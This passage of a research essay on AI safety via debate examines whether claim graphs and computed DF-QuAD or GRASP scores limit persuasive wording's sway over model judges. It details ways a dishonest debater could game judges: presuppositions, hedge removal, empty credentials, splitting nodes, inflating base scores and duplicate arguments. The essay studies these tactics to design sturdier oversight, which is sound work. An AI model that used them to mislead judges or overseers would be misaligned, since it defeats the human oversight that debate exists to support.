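Comparing the prose versions would show how much persuasive wording alone changes verdicts, which the detective debates could not. If the wording changes verdicts less in the graphs, the graph format has reduced the influence of style. Comparing plain prose with a plain graph would test whether the graph keeps the content in a form judges can use. If judges are less accurate with the plain graph, its links and short claims lack something useful that the sentences supplied.

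A third format, showing judges the same short claims as a numbered list without edges, would help explain any improvement. If judges did as well with the list as with the graph, the benefit would come from shortening the text, and there would be no need to draw the links.

The experiment would have to be large. Suppose persuasive wording in prose raises the share of judges who side with whoever uses it from 50% to 58.6%, the same 8.6-point shift that the manipulations produced in the detective debates. If the graph removed this effect, researchers would need about 520 verdicts on persuasive debates in each format to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the graph only halved the effect, they would need about 2,100 in each format. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 85% to 80% between plain prose and a plain graph would take about 900 verdicts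 in each format. These figures assume that every verdict is independent. Models can easily supply thousands of verdicts, but asking the same model about the same debate many times adds little information, so researchers would also need hundreds of different debates.

The researchers would decide which side gets the persuasive wording, so this design cannot show whether the side with the truth tends to sound better when debaters write for themselves. Testing that would take a second set of debates, in which the debaters write freely and the researchers then rewrite both sides in the same plain prose without changing any claims. If judges were more accurate with the original speeches than with the rewrites, the debaters' style would have been helping the judges find the right answer.

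## Persuasion that survives inside the nodes

### One claim in five wordings

Node 9 of the holiday graph is Alice's claim that one applicant waited five weeks for a passport. She has no evidence for it, and she uses it to support node 10, the claim that nobody can trust the passport office's figures. She could have worded node 9 in several ways.

| Version | Node 9 | What changes |
|---|---|---|
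| Neutral | One applicant waited five weeks. | Nothing |
| Loaded | One poor applicant waited five whole weeks. | The tone |
| Hedged | One applicant may have waited five weeks. | The claim |
| Overconfident | One applicant undoubtedly waited five weeks. | The tone, and perhaps the claim |
| With a presupposition | Another applicant waited five weeks. | The claim |

"Poor" and "whole" give Bob nothing to rebut, so the loaded version differs from the neutral one only in style. The hedged version is a weaker claim. Bob can object to the neutral node by pointing out that Alice doesn't know it is true, but in the hedged node Alice already concedes this.

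"Undoubtedly" is a borderline case. Most readers would take it as emphasis, which is a matter of style. But if the rules hold debaters to the confidence they express, the word becomes part of the claim, and Bob can attack it because the node has no evidence attached.

"Another" probably helps Alice most. It implies that at least one earlier applicant had a long wait, which makes a single case look like part of a pattern and the support for node 10 look stronger. Even if Bob replies that another applicant did *not* wait five weeks, he still seems to accept that there was an earlier one. A careful converter would give the implied claim its own node, but would first have to notice the word "another". All five versions are seven words or shorter, so a length limit wouldn't exclude any of them.

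### Framing and certainty in short texts

Psychologists call it a framing effect when people decide differently because the same options are described differently. A node could hold either "Nine in ten expedited passports arrive on time" or "one in ten arrives late." Both report the same fact, so Bob could not rebut one without rebutting the other.

Framing can mislead language models even in simple arithmetic. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) gave models short numerical comparisons in which the right answer was always "more", "less" or "equal", and found that the framing pushed their errors in a consistent direction. Neither length nor storytelling can explain such errors, and the models needed no outside knowledge. However, the framing was part of the problem itself, and a judge may be more wary of wording from an advocate.

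*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tests the effect of expressed certainty more clearly, using short texts. Five language models were given reference answers and marked short answers to factual questions as right or wrong. The researchers added phrases such as "I am confident that" or "I'm not sure, but" without changing the answer. The table shows how often each judge accepted right answers written by GPT-4.

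| Judge | No added phrase | Confident phrase | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Two of the judges gave much less support to correct answers when they were hedged, while confident phrases did not increase support from any judge. With judges like these, a debater would do best to use plain, unhedged statements, which is how short nodes tend to read anyway.

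GPT-4o also accepted fewer wrong answers when they contained a hedge (11% instead of 18%), so part of the effect was a stricter cutoff. But its acceptance of right answers fell more. In signal detection theory, the cutoff is measured by *c*, which rose from about −0.3 to 0.3, and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is measured by *d′*, which fell from about 2.4 to 1.8.

A further test was closer to debate, because the judges had to choose between a right and a wrong response. Without any added phrases, Llama 3 70B chose correctly 88.5% of the time and GPT-4o 93.3%. When only the right response had a hedge, their accuracy fell to 72.0% and 88.3%. When both responses had one, accuracy was close to what it had been without added phrases (87.2% and 93.1%). The risk is therefore that an honest debater who admits doubt will lose to a dishonest one who doesn't.

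These phrases seemed to have almost no effect on people. Nine annotators, three for each version, marked 100 answers and were right 87.3% of the time with no added phrase, 87.3% with a confident one and 87.0% with a hedge. But tone had little room to affect their marking because they could compare each answer with the reference, which a debate judge can't do.

All five model judges date from 2024 or earlier. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested assertive wording on five small open models. The models compared two summaries with the same content, one of them rewritten to sound more certain. The rewriting raised that summary's share of verdicts by 4 to 11 percentage points. An assertive tone throughout a text may work better than a confident phrase added to a short answer. However, the study tested whole summaries, so it is less direct evidence about single nodes,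 and it reports no confidence intervals.

They also varied how the judges reached a verdict. Telling the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency increased the shift to between 8 and 14 points. This counts somewhat against Liu and colleagues' suggestion that checklists and rubrics might protect judges, although a rubric for debates need not include fluency. The shift fell to 2 points or less when the judges first had to write notes with quoted passages and then score the summaries using only those notes.

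Writing notes from quoted passages is similar to building a claim graph with verified quotes, so this result is encouraging. However, these judges also declared far more ties. Without misleading cues, they called 82% to 94% of the pairs equal, which was the right answer for summaries with the same content. A debate judge has to pick a winner, so the protection may be weaker there.

### Credentials and citations

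A debater can easily put a credential in a node. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of wording that can bias news readers, classes an appeal to authority as a problem when the credential replaces evidence. In one of its examples, a "leading nutrition expert" warns that changes to a product could be devastating for children. In another, the same expert reports a 12% increase in adverse outcomes from a study of 4,200 people. A claim graph should keep the second statement because an opponent could look up the study and dispute it, whereas the warning gives the judge only the expert's standing to rely on.

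A source's status can by itself sway model judges. When *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached short source labels to responses, judges most favored those labeled as an expert's, followed by those labeled as a human's, a language model's, and of unknown origin. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) varied the expertise of people endorsing answers to scientific, legal and medical questions, and also found a hierarchy. Steering the models away from this bias improved their performance, so the endorsements had evidently led them to some wrong answers.

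Some of a label's effect may come from adding any sentence. Lukassen and colleagues added notes about the supposed identity of the assistant that wrote a response, such as "refugee". For a typical typed decision model, these notes changed about 3 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, while a control note that said "software engineer" changed about 4. Experiments on credentials need a similar control.

Citations have less predictable effects. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tested seven models on true and false claims paired with real and invented citations. Both kinds of citation made the models hallucinate, or state false things as fact, more often. The increase was largest, at 3 to 22 points, when an invented citation accompanied a true claim. The publication's prestige made almost no difference.

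*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) added unearned authority to wrong answers. Models that reason at length before answering were more susceptible to it on factual questions than on human-preference data. On one preference dataset, accuracy rose by 8%, possibly because the reference prompted a closer check. Invented citations also backfired with the typed models that Lukassen and colleagues tested, and the 2026 language models favored good responses less when they contained one.

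A debater could not rely on a credential or a citation to persuade an unknown judge, but if it trained against one fixed judge, it could learn how that judge responds to them and write accordingly. Verified quotes would not prevent this, because software can confirm that an expert made a statement but not that the expert had good grounds for it.

These cues matter most when a verdict is close, and evenly matched debaters will produce many close verdicts. In most of the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, a cue reversed 30% of the verdicts that typed models had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. The exceptions were emotional tone and citations on the better response, which also reversed confident verdicts.

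### Choosing the facts and the top claim

A debater can avoid every tactic described so far and still mislead. Suppose the rules ban loaded words, credentials and presuppositions, and software checks every fact. Suppose 40 applicants have posted their waiting times online, and 30 received their passports within two weeks. Alice adds four nodes about people who waited longer, and Bob adds four about people who didn't. All eight nodes are true and plainly worded, yet the graph makes the split look even, when three quarters of the applicants had their passports within two weeks.

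Bob can correct this by stating in one more node that 30 of the 40 passports arrived within two weeks. That is how debate is supposed to deal with selective evidence. But Bob has to know the total, realise that it matters and have room for another node. If he doesn't give the total, the judge cannot tell from the graph whether Alice picked four late passports out of 10 or out of 400.

Selection can also help the truth, as it probably did in the QuALITY debates, where the right answer usually had more passages supporting it. This advantage would shrink if the available evidence were misleading, or if the judge couldn't tell a strong passage from a weak one.

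The *GRASP* prompts made both sides cover the same topics. This stops a debater from ignoring an unfavourable one, but the debater can still choose the most favourable facts about it.

The phrasing of the top claim determines which facts are relevant. If the claim is "You should go to Bali", the passport is one consideration among many, including beaches, prices and weather, but if it is "You can get to Bali in time", the passport is nearly the whole debate. Alice would much prefer to have the narrower claim at the top of the graph, and she could bring this about without saying anything false or loaded.

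Even with the subject fixed, the judge may lean towards whichever option the top claim names. The design of *FramingQA* (2026) could detect this. Each of its questions on law, medicine, finance or robotics names either the right answer or a wrong one, and appears in a plain and a negated form. Negation reverses the correct reply but leaves the named option unchanged, so researchers can separate a model's knowledge of the facts from its tendency to agree with the option in the question.

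Experimenters could run a similar check on a claim graph by showing it to some judges under the top claim "Alaska is the better choice" and to others under "Bali is the better choice". If the verdicts differ, the wording of the top claim is affecting them. This check would not catch a change of subject from holidays to passports. To prevent that, experimenters would have to set the top claims themselves.

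### When structure acts as style

A tidy layout can influence a judge too. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had five language models compare 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, with headings, bullet points and bold type. The models saw each pair in both orders. On a scale from 0 (no preference) to 1 (always choosing markdown), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3 70B 0.40 and GPT-4o 0.10.

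Markdown might simply be easier to read. To check this, Soumik and a volunteer went through 30 of the pairs and picked the version they would rather read and use.

| Who chose | Markdown chosen |
|---|---|
| Two human annotators | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 53% |

Four of the five models chose markdown much more often than the people did. But the human rate is uncertain, with a margin of error of about 13 points. It comes from two people, one of them the study's author, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs, barely more than chance. The models could also declare a tie. When ties are excluded, Llama's rate rises to 96%, and GPT-4o's becomes 57%, the same as the human rate.

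The preference also varied by topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 always chose markdown for mathematics, but Claude had no overall preference in creative writing. Soumik acknowledges that headings and lists may make technical answers easier to follow, so some of the apparent bias could be a sensible preference.

If judges trust claim graphs too much, that should favour neither side of a debate, because both sides' claims would appear in the same kind of box. But one side's part of the graph might look more complete because it has longer chains of support or an entry in every evidence field. The image judges that Cai and colleagues tested were not fooled by explanations that lacked specifics, which is somewhat reassuring. A dishonest debater would have to fill the boxes with specific claims, though these could still be false.

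Judges, and the people who rely on their decisions, may also feel surer of the overall verdict when the reasoning behind it looks orderly. Soumik measured preferences between answers, not trust in a verdict, and did not test graphs. An experimenter could test for this effect by presenting the same weak debates as prose and as graphs, then comparing judges' confidence and accuracy. If graphs raise confidence but not accuracy, the added trust is unwarranted.

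### Rewriting the nodes in neutral words

One remedy is to have a language model rewrite every node in neutral wording before the judge sees it. The five versions of node 9 show how much judgement this takes. The rewriter should delete "poor" and "whole", and usually "undoubtedly", but keep "may have". It should also state what "another" implies as a separate claim, which Alice can then defend or withdraw.

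Models can change the content of arguments when they rewrite them. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked several language models to improve student essays and other argumentative texts, and measured what changed. The essays shrank by averages of about 5% to 37%, but very short texts, the closest match to nodes, grew by about 40%, apparently because the models added detail. In a claim graph, an added detail could be a claim that the debater never made.

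Llama 3.1, the strongest model in the study, most often edited the essays by merging sentences. In a debate, this kind of edit could rejoin claims that had been split into separate nodes. Llama 3.1 also used more words of four to six syllables, which could make plain nodes sound more like jargon. The English texts became more negative in tone, and models rated the rewritten arguments as more persuasive.

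Huber and Niklaus had asked for better arguments, and making arguments more persuasive is a reasonable way to follow that instruction. A model told to remove persuasive wording might behave differently, and newer models may follow such an instruction more precisely. Still, the results are a good reason to check neutral rewrites for added claims as well as leftover persuasive wording.

A bad rewrite can mislead the judge by removing hedges. Suppose Alice's case depends on three independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being true, and she honestly writes "probably" in each node. Her case needs all three to be true, and the chance of that is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If a rewriter removes the hedges, the judge sees three flat statements and a conclusion that looks certain.

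Keeping the hedges is also a problem, since some model judges penalise them even when the answer is right. A compromise would be to replace each hedge with a label from a fixed scale, so that "may", "might" and "could well" all get the same label. This would preserve some of the uncertainty and remove the variation in phrasing. But Alice would still choose how certain to sound, and if a formula computed the verdict, her choice would be one of its inputs.

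### Letting the opponent challenge the wording

Defenders of the format can reply that an opponent will answer loaded wording because it is easier to single out in a short node. Bob might miss the word "another" in a long speech, or decide that answering it would use up words he needs for his main argument. The word stands out in a five-word node, and he can attach the attack "Alice has not identified any other applicant."

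This reply is convincing for presuppositions, empty credentials and overstated confidence, which an opponent can rebut, but not for pure style, which by definition makes no claim to dispute. Bob could complain that "poor" is meant to win sympathy, but that wouldn't make Alice's claim less likely to be true. The rules would need a separate procedure for style, such as letting Bob strike out a word if the claim stays the same without it.

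A challenge may also fail to change the judge's mind. When Petrović and colleagues showed people an appeal to nature, many still rated it highly, even when an arrow showed another argument attacking it. A debater who can challenge wording may also do so in bad faith. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics training, the critic sometimes quibbled over the wording of the problem instead of finding errors in the solution.

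None of the experiments described so far tested whether opponents catch loaded words more often in nodes than in speeches, or whether judges then discount those words. None trained debaters against a judge who saw only a claim graph, either. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* did roughly the reverse, since its models saw the full text of the arguments without the links. Kenton and colleagues came closer with numbered steps, because they trained a model to win a judge's approval with short pieces of text, but they used no links and no opponent.

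Training debaters would be a much harder test of the format than the fixed phrases most of these researchers tried. Researchers could train one set of debaters against judges who read speeches and another against judges who see only graphs, then compare how often each set wins when arguing for the right answer and when arguing for the wrong one. If the win rate for wrong answers rose faster than the win rate for right answers under the graph, the debaters would be learning to exploit the judge through the nodes.

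## How scoring a graph can bring length and confidence back

If wording inside the nodes can still sway a judge, one response is to compute the verdict instead. Each claim gets a base score, which is its strength before counting its supporters and attackers. A fixed rule then calculates the strength of the top claim, so the same graph and scores always produce the same verdict. But someone has to supply the nodes and scores, and debaters can influence both.

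### The DF-QuAD rule

In *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* (2016), Rago, Toni and colleagues introduced DF-QuAD, a rule meant for cooperative decisions, such as whether a building management system or the users should control the ventilation in a dining room. Under an older rule, QuAD, a single objection to user control cut that option's strength from 0.950 to 0.675. Rago and colleagues considered this drop disproportionate for engineering decisions. Under DF-QuAD, the strength fell only to 0.850.

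All scores lie between 0 and 1. A claim with no supporters or attackers keeps its base score. For any other claim, the calculation has three steps:

1. Combine the strengths of its *n* attackers, *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, into one number: *v*ₐ = 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)…(1 − *a*ₙ). With no attackers, *v*ₐ is 0.
2. Combine the strengths of its *m* supporters, *s*₁ to *s*ₘ, in the same way: *v*ₛ = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…(1 − *s*ₘ). With no supporters, *v*ₛ is 0.
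3. Adjust the claim's own base score, *v*₀. If *v*ₛ is at least as large as *v*ₐ, the final strength is *v*₀ + (1 − *v*₀)(*v*ₛ − *v*ₐ). Otherwise it is *v*₀ − *v*₀(*v*ₐ − *v*ₛ).

The gap between support and attack therefore sets how far the claim moves from its base score towards 1 or 0.

Alice's claim that the passport will not arrive in time has a base score of 0.5. One node supports it (the office's figure excludes delivery) and one attacks it (expedited service takes only two weeks). Both nodes score 0.6 in the first row below. All the scores are invented.

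| What the debaters do | *v*ₛ | *v*ₐ | Final strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supporter and one attacker, both at 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Confident wording lifts the supporter to 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Alice splits the supporter into two nodes at 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Alice uses ten weak supporters at 0.2 instead | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Both debaters split their node into two at 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

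Wording still affects the result through the base score, and length still affects it through the number of nodes. Splitting one claim helps Alice slightly more than the large rise in confidence does, and ten weak claims help her even more. Bob can cancel the gain by splitting his own node, but then both sides have a reason to keep adding nodes.

Splitting one supporter into two would be harmless if each half scored about 0.37, because two supporters at 0.37 count as much as one at 0.6. But a scorer who looks at each node separately has no reason to lower the scores.

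The formula in the first two steps also gives the probability that at least one of several independent events happens. That suits independent reasons, since two good ones should count for more than one, but not two paraphrases of the same reason. It is badly wrong for claims that must all be true. Alice's three "probably" claims had only a 51% chance of all being true, but as separate supporters at 0.8 each, they would have a combined support of 0.992.

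Claims that are certain but prove little cause a related problem. Rago, Čyras and Toni show in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation* that a single supporter at full strength brings the combined support to 1, whatever the others score. Alice's flight booking proves that "You fly in 16 days." If that node scores 1 because it is certainly true, and nothing attacks the claim it supports, it also becomes certain that the passport will be late. To avoid this, the base score has to reflect both whether a claim is true and how strongly it supports the one above it. That is much harder to judge and leaves more room for wording to affect the score.

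DF-QuAD does completely remove the influence of the order in which debaters add their arguments. But adding a supporting argument can never lower a claim's strength, so nothing in the rule discourages padding. Rago and colleagues also showed how to work backwards from a desired result to a base score that would produce it. In the ventilation example, the two options would have tied if the objection's base score had been 0.05 instead of the 0.2 their figures imply. They presented this as a helpful feature but noted that it would be undesirable "where manipulation could be a problem". Debate is such a case, since a debater who knows the rule can calculate which score to inflate.

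### Letting a language model set the scores

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a language model supplies the whole graph. The model writes arguments for and against a claim, up to a set width and depth, and gives each a base score. DF-QuAD then computes the claim's strength, and the system labels the claim true if the result is above 0.5. On general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine, the system performed about as well as asking the model directly or having it reason step by step. Its advantage is that a user can see which argument led to the answer, change a score and get a predictable change in the result.

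In their example, the claim is that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The supporting argument, that his works were once controversial, scores 0.85. The attacking argument, which begins by citing a lack of precise historical records, scores 0.70, although missing records are hardly evidence that there was no ban. The claim's final score is 0.75. Under DF-QuAD, these arguments would raise a base score of 0.5 only to 0.575, so the claim's base score must have been about 0.71. Most of the apparent confidence in the verdict would then come from that base score rather than from the arguments.

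Freedman and colleagues did not train the model specifically to score arguments. They thought comparing its scores with people's would be of limited use because people would probably disagree with each other, so they judged the scores by how often the final answers were right. That is a sensible test of the whole system, but it might not reveal whether a base score depends partly on wording. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, point out that nobody checks the base scores in such systems, or whether each link should be a support or an attack.

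A wrong link can do more damage than a wrong score. If the system mistook Alice's supporter for a second attacker in the first row of the table, the strength of her claim would fall from 0.50 to 0.08.

None of these researchers reworded a claim and measured the change in its base score. The nearest evidence is from model judges that grade single answers. The persuasive phrases that Hwang and colleagues tested raised average marks by at most 8%. The same increase would raise Alice's supporter from 0.6 to about 0.65 and the claim above it from 0.50 to 0.52, which is a much smaller gain than splitting a node gives but enough to break a tie. Hedging could matter more, because it made GPT-4o accept about a fifth fewer correct answers. A proportional fall would lower an honest supporter from 0.6 to 0.48 and the claim above it to 0.44. These conversions are rough because marking an answer against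 a reference is a different task from scoring an argument.

In *ART*, Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026) also distrust scores given in isolation. They say such scores handle redundancy poorly, use inconsistent scales and carry the judge's biases, although they don't test for effects of wording. In their system, a judge model compares every supporting argument with every attacking one and picks the more persuasive of each pair. The system turns the results into a relative score for each argument, averages it with the isolated score, and applies a DF-QuAD-style rule.

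They report better accuracy than Freedman and colleagues' method on the same three kinds of question. Keeping the isolated scores in the average also improved accuracy by about 3% over using the comparisons alone, so those scores evidently contain useful information. But the main tests used only one supporting argument and one attacking argument per claim, which allows a single comparison. The formula then gives the winning argument a score of 0.5 or above and the losing argument 0.5 or below, so the verdict depends heavily on which one the judge found more persuasive. The comparison step therefore brings back the kind of judgement about persuasiveness that computing the verdict was supposed to avoid.

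### Scoring by attack and defence

The ranking method in *GRASP* has no base scores. Every argument starts with a strength of 1, and the graph does the rest. Defences come from the language model's attack ratings. When one argument attacks another's attacker, the strength of that defence is the product of the two ratings, added up over every such route. The algorithm then updates the strength of each argument, *j*:

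*new strength of j* = (1 + 0.6 × *defence of j*) / (1 + *attack on j*)

Here the attack on *j* is the sum of its attack ratings, each multiplied by the attacker's current strength. Its defence is a similar sum over its defenders. The algorithm moves each strength 90% of the way to its new value and repeats until the strengths settle.

The researchers tested whether six judge models would agree more on how to rank the arguments in their StructDebate dataset. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

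| | Stand-alone arguments | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judges rank the full text | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Judges rank the full text after reading a definition of a well-defended argument | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| *GRASP* ranks from each judge's attack ratings | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Agreement between judges roughly doubled, but it improved less for the top ranks, which matter most for picking a winner. The average overlap between two judges' top three arguments rose from 39% to 51% for stand-alone arguments and from 41% to 49% for debates. The dataset has no correct ranking, and judges with the same bias would also agree, so greater agreement doesn't show greater accuracy.

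The attacks in the graph still come from a language model's ratings, and these ratings vary between models. In one debate of 20 arguments, ten on each side, some judges gave a positive attack rating to only 50% to 65% of the ordered pairs, while others did so for 95% or more. Only 53% of the ordered pairs cross from one side to the other, so the second group of judges must also have given positive ratings, perhaps very low ones, to pairs on the same side.

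Wording could affect these ratings as well. The argument for police warrants that refers to "unilateral street-level discretion" ranked first based on five judges' attack ratings and second based on the other judge's. When five judges ranked the arguments directly from the text, it came between 5th and 20th. It may have ranked higher on attack ratings because it answered its opponents well, rather than because of its loaded phrases. Testing that would require rating a plainly worded version.

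Duplicate arguments still help a side when base scores are removed. Suppose Alice and Bob have one argument each, and each attacks the other with a rating of 0.6. With the default settings, both arguments settle at a strength of about 0.79. If Alice enters her argument twice, both copies rise to 1.14 and Bob's argument falls to 0.52, because each copy defends the other by attacking Bob's argument. Adding up each side's strengths to find a winner would then reward the duplicate a second time.

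### The precedent of policy debate

In American policy debate, teams compete over a record of separate points. Judges usually take notes on a chart with a column for each speech so they can follow each argument across the round, and many judges treat an unanswered argument as conceded. A team can therefore gain by making more points than its opponents have time to answer.

A former competitor describes the result in *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026). Speakers read at about 300 words a minute to fit in as many arguments as possible, which comes to about 2,400 words in an eight-minute opening speech. The post calls this a normalised way of gaming the rules and asks whether AI debaters with a limit on their output would develop a compressed, inhuman language to fit in more arguments too.

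In the comments on the post, David Africa, a former tournament winner and judge, says that debaters also learned to use buzzwords such as "structural reasons" incorrectly because judges rewarded them. Speakers in the charted format still used style, but they learned a different one that outsiders find hard to follow.

These are recollections rather than measurements, and the post attributes the problem to the fixed speaking time, not the chart. Judges who scored rapid speeches from memory might also reward speed. The precedent does show that a time limit doesn't limit the number of points unless it also limits how fast people can make them. At least one rule in policy debate helps. Speakers may not introduce new arguments in the rebuttal speeches, so they have to use the final exchanges to deal with the points already made.

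### Defences and their costs

Merging duplicate claims would be the most direct way to deal with splitting. Software can easily find two identical nodes, but deciding whether two differently worded claims make the same point takes a person or a language model. Bąba and Chudziak's results suggest that a model would make mistakes. They had Gemini 3.7 Flash check 112 argument graphs that human annotators had drawn correctly, and it incorrectly flagged structural errors in 11 of them. When it checked each correct graph three times, its verdict changed on about 6% of them. It repeatedly mistook a premise that blocks an argument for one that supports it.

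Ordinary software caught all the structural defects the researchers had planted, such as missing fields and loops, in about a millisecond and without rejecting a correct graph. But the researchers did not test either method on paraphrases, which ordinary software can't recognise. Wrongly merging reasons lowers an honest debater's score. If Alice has two independent reasons at 0.6 against one attacker at 0.6, she should score 0.62, but merging her reasons takes her back to 0.50.

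Limiting the number of nodes avoids having to decide what counts as a duplicate. Wadhwa and colleagues give each claim equally many supporters and attackers, so neither side can win just by adding more of them. This puts whichever side has more good reasons at a disadvantage, and that may well be the side with the right answer. Debaters would also try to fit several claims into each node, so a limit on nodes would need a limit on words as well.

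A designer could also change the rule so that only the strongest supporting claim and the strongest attacking claim count. Debaters would then gain nothing by splitting a claim, but they would also get no credit for finding a second independent reason.

A designer could keep confident wording out of the scores by giving every claim the same base score. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* set them all to 0.5, for example. Alice's unsupported claim about one applicant would then start with the same score as the flight booking that proves her departure date. Equal base scores also make length more important. If no node has supporters or attackers of its own, the side with more nodes always wins.

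Letting the opponent contest scores preserves the differences between strong and weak evidence. If confident wording has lifted Alice's supporter to 0.8, an attack from Bob with a strength of just 0.25 brings it back to 0.6. But the same attack would lower an honest claim just as much, and under DF-QuAD an added attacker never strengthens its target. Bob therefore has an incentive to object to everything. A penalty for failed objections would discourage this, but a person or model would have to decide which objections had failed, and could again be swayed by how the two sides put their case.

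*GRASP* suggests a more modest use for computed scores, as a check on arguments that persuade people but have little support in the graph. An experimenter could let a judge decide the debate, then review any case where the computed result differs from the judge's decision. Padding and inflated scores could then trigger a needless review or prevent a useful one, but they could not decide the debate by themselves. The wording of the nodes could still influence the judge.
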